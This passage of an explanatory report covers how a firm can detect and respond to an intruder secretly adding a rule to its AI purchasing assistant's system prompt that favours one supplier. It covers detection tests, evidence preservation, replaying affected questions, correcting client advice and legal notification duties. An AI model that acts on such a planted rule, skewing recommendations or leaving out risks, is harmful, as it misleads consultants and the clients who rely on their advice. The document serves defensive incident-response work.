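Only 23% of the services the researchers could reach provided these probabilities. Their 2026 method needs only the model's replies. It looks for inputs on which two first tokens are almost equally likely, so that a tiny change in the model makes one of them stop appearing. If each token has a 50% chance, three replies from an unchanged model will all start with the same token 25% of the time. One input is therefore a poor test, but the chance of this happening on all five of the inputs the researchers used is 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%. The method scored an AUC of 0.9 and cost $2.20 a year. It found eight changes among 53 services in 23 days. One of the changes matched a supplier's public notice that it had replaced the model.

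Both methods could in principle detect a changed system prompt if the firm ran the test through its assistant, because the model would then receive the altered prompt with every question. But the controlled tests were run only on changes to the model's parameters. Neither method reveals the cause of a difference, so a firm would have to check each alert against its own approved releases.

Wang and colleagues provide some evidence that text-comparison tests can detect altered prompts. They tested five small models, changing each only by adding a single space, a short sentence or a customer-service prompt of about 50 tokens. One established test detected a change in 10 of the 15 cases, and another did so in 8. Wang and colleagues count these as false alarms because they want to detect replaced models, but a firm looking for altered prompts would count them as successes. Adding one rule to a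 prompt of several thousand words would probably be harder to detect than adding a prompt where there was none.

AgentProv, their own method, compares which tools a model chooses for the same task. It reported a change in only one of the 15 cases, yet distinguished all 630 pairs of different models. So if the wording of answers changes but the choice of tools does not, a changed prompt is a more likely cause than a changed model. The method uses 1,000 questions and can miss an intermittent change. When half the requests still went to the genuine model, it missed the replacement in both tests.

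Token counts are a simpler clue. Suppliers usually report how many tokens they processed, so an unexplained increase for a fixed question can reveal added text. Wang and colleagues compared these counts with the official format for 75 services and found that 44% differed. This check would miss an edit that left the count unchanged.

These general tests will probably miss a document about one supplier, because they never cause the assistant to retrieve it. They will probably also miss a rule that the software loads only for one team or client.

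### The first hours after a discovery

Suppose a firm discovers that someone has added the rule favouring certificate holders to its purchasing assistant. The firm should first stop the assistant, or at least prevent anyone from changing it, and save the altered prompt, the logs, the stored conversations and the backups. Restoring the old prompt before saving these would overwrite the evidence. The firm also has to suspend automatic deletion, which might otherwise remove the oldest records during the investigation. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 (2024) recommends that organisations preserve the integrity and origin of incident data, so people without access to the assistant should hold the copies.

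Next, the firm closes the route the attacker used and then restores the last approved prompt, because an intruder who still has access could change it again. Under the NIST framework, organisations should also verify backups before using them, since a recent backup may already contain the altered text. The firm should then clear stored answers and other caches, and have staff start new conversations so that earlier recommendations of Cedar don't influence new answers.

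The date of the change determines how much work the firm has to review. The audit log may give the exact time. If it doesn't, investigators can look for the added rule in old backups of the prompt. They start with a backup from the middle of the period. If it contains the rule, they search the earlier half next, and if not, the later half, and they keep halving the period until they find the day. For a year of nightly backups, this takes at most nine checks, assuming the rule stayed in place once added. If the firm can't establish a date, it has to treat every answer since the prompt was last verified as potentially affected.

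### From affected answers to client work

The firm can now list the conversations that used the altered prompt. If the rule was active for 30 days on an assistant as busy as Lilli and 0.5% of questions concerned suppliers, about 2,500 of the half a million questions asked would need attention. A search for supplier names will find many of these, but will miss one such as "Which of these two is the safer choice?" with the bids attached. The firm could use the context record to see what the consultant was comparing.

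The record also lets the firm repeat each question with the approved prompt and otherwise identical material. Each question should be asked several times, because a single different answer may be due to chance. Asking all 2,500 questions five times would take 12,500 requests, less than a normal day's traffic. Investigators should first look at cases where the recommendation changes. However, an unchanged recommendation does not show that the original answer was sound, because the altered prompt may have made the assistant leave out a risk. The comparison is less reliable if the AI supplier has replaced the model in the meantime.

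The firm must then find out what people did with the answers. A consultant may have rejected the recommendation, copied it into a slide, or mentioned it in a meeting without writing it down. The firm should show each person the relevant conversation instead of asking whether they remember a suspicious answer. It can also search shared files, including drafts emailed to clients, for Cedar's name and incorrect score. Checking 2,000 answers at ten minutes each would take one person about eight weeks, so the firm should start with decisions that clients can still reverse, such as contracts they have not yet signed.

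Restoring the prompt, or even deleting the conversation, does not change this past work. A client may already have rejected Alder, signed a contract with Cedar and told its bank what costs to plan for. The consultant may no longer know where the recommendation came from, and the client may never have known that an assistant produced it.

To correct the advice, someone who has not seen the assistant's recommendation should repeat the comparison using the original documents. The client then needs to know which conclusion was wrong, which decisions may depend on it, and what the corrected comparison shows. A purchasing manager, for example, needs to be told that Alder scored 31 and Cedar 38, not only that the assistant had a technical problem. The firm also has to mark old reports as withdrawn and remove them from the knowledge base. If the client has already signed, the firm may have to help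 it renegotiate or limit the damage, and the firm's insurer and lawyers will want to know before it discusses compensation.

### Whom the firm has to tell

No general law requires a firm to report every manipulated AI answer. A firm's duties depend on what the attacker accessed, who was harmed, and what kind of professional gave the advice. These are some of the main rules in Europe and the United States.

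| Rule | Who has to act | Trigger | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Articles 33 and 34 | The organisation responsible for the personal data | A breach of personal data, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | The regulator within 72 hours where feasible; the people affected without undue delay if the risk to them is high |
| US Securities and Exchange Commission, Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | Listed companies that file this form | A cybersecurity incident that the company considers material | Four business days after it reaches that conclusion |
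| Solicitors Regulation Authority's Code of Conduct, paragraph 7.11 | Solicitors in England and Wales | Something goes wrong and the client suffers loss or harm | Promptly |
| US audit standard AS 2905 | Auditors of listed companies | The auditor learns of earlier facts that might have changed its report | An investigation as soon as practicable |

The GDPR's definition of a breach includes unlawful alteration of personal data as well as theft. A rule that changes only the ranking of companies may not meet that definition. But an intruder who could write to the assistant's database could perhaps also read staff conversations, and that would be a breach. The 72-hour deadline for reporting a breach starts when the firm becomes aware of it, so the firm can't wait until it has reviewed every answer. Article 33 lets the firm supply information in stages, and requires it to document even breaches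 it doesn't have to report. If the firm only processes the data on a client's behalf, it has to notify the client without undue delay.

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, such as serious harm to someone's health or a violation of fundamental rights. An assistant that ranks job applicants could count as high-risk, but one that compares suppliers normally would not.

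Management consultants have no profession-wide code like the one that binds solicitors. Their duty to correct a supplier comparison comes mainly from the client contract and the general law on negligence and misrepresentation. The contract can require the firm to notify the client whenever it discovers that manipulation may have affected its advice, even if no personal data leaked. The firm needs a similar promise from its own suppliers, because it can't tell clients which answers it was unable to trace if it doesn't know its records are incomplete. Microsoft, for example, did not notify customers about the gap in Copilot's log.
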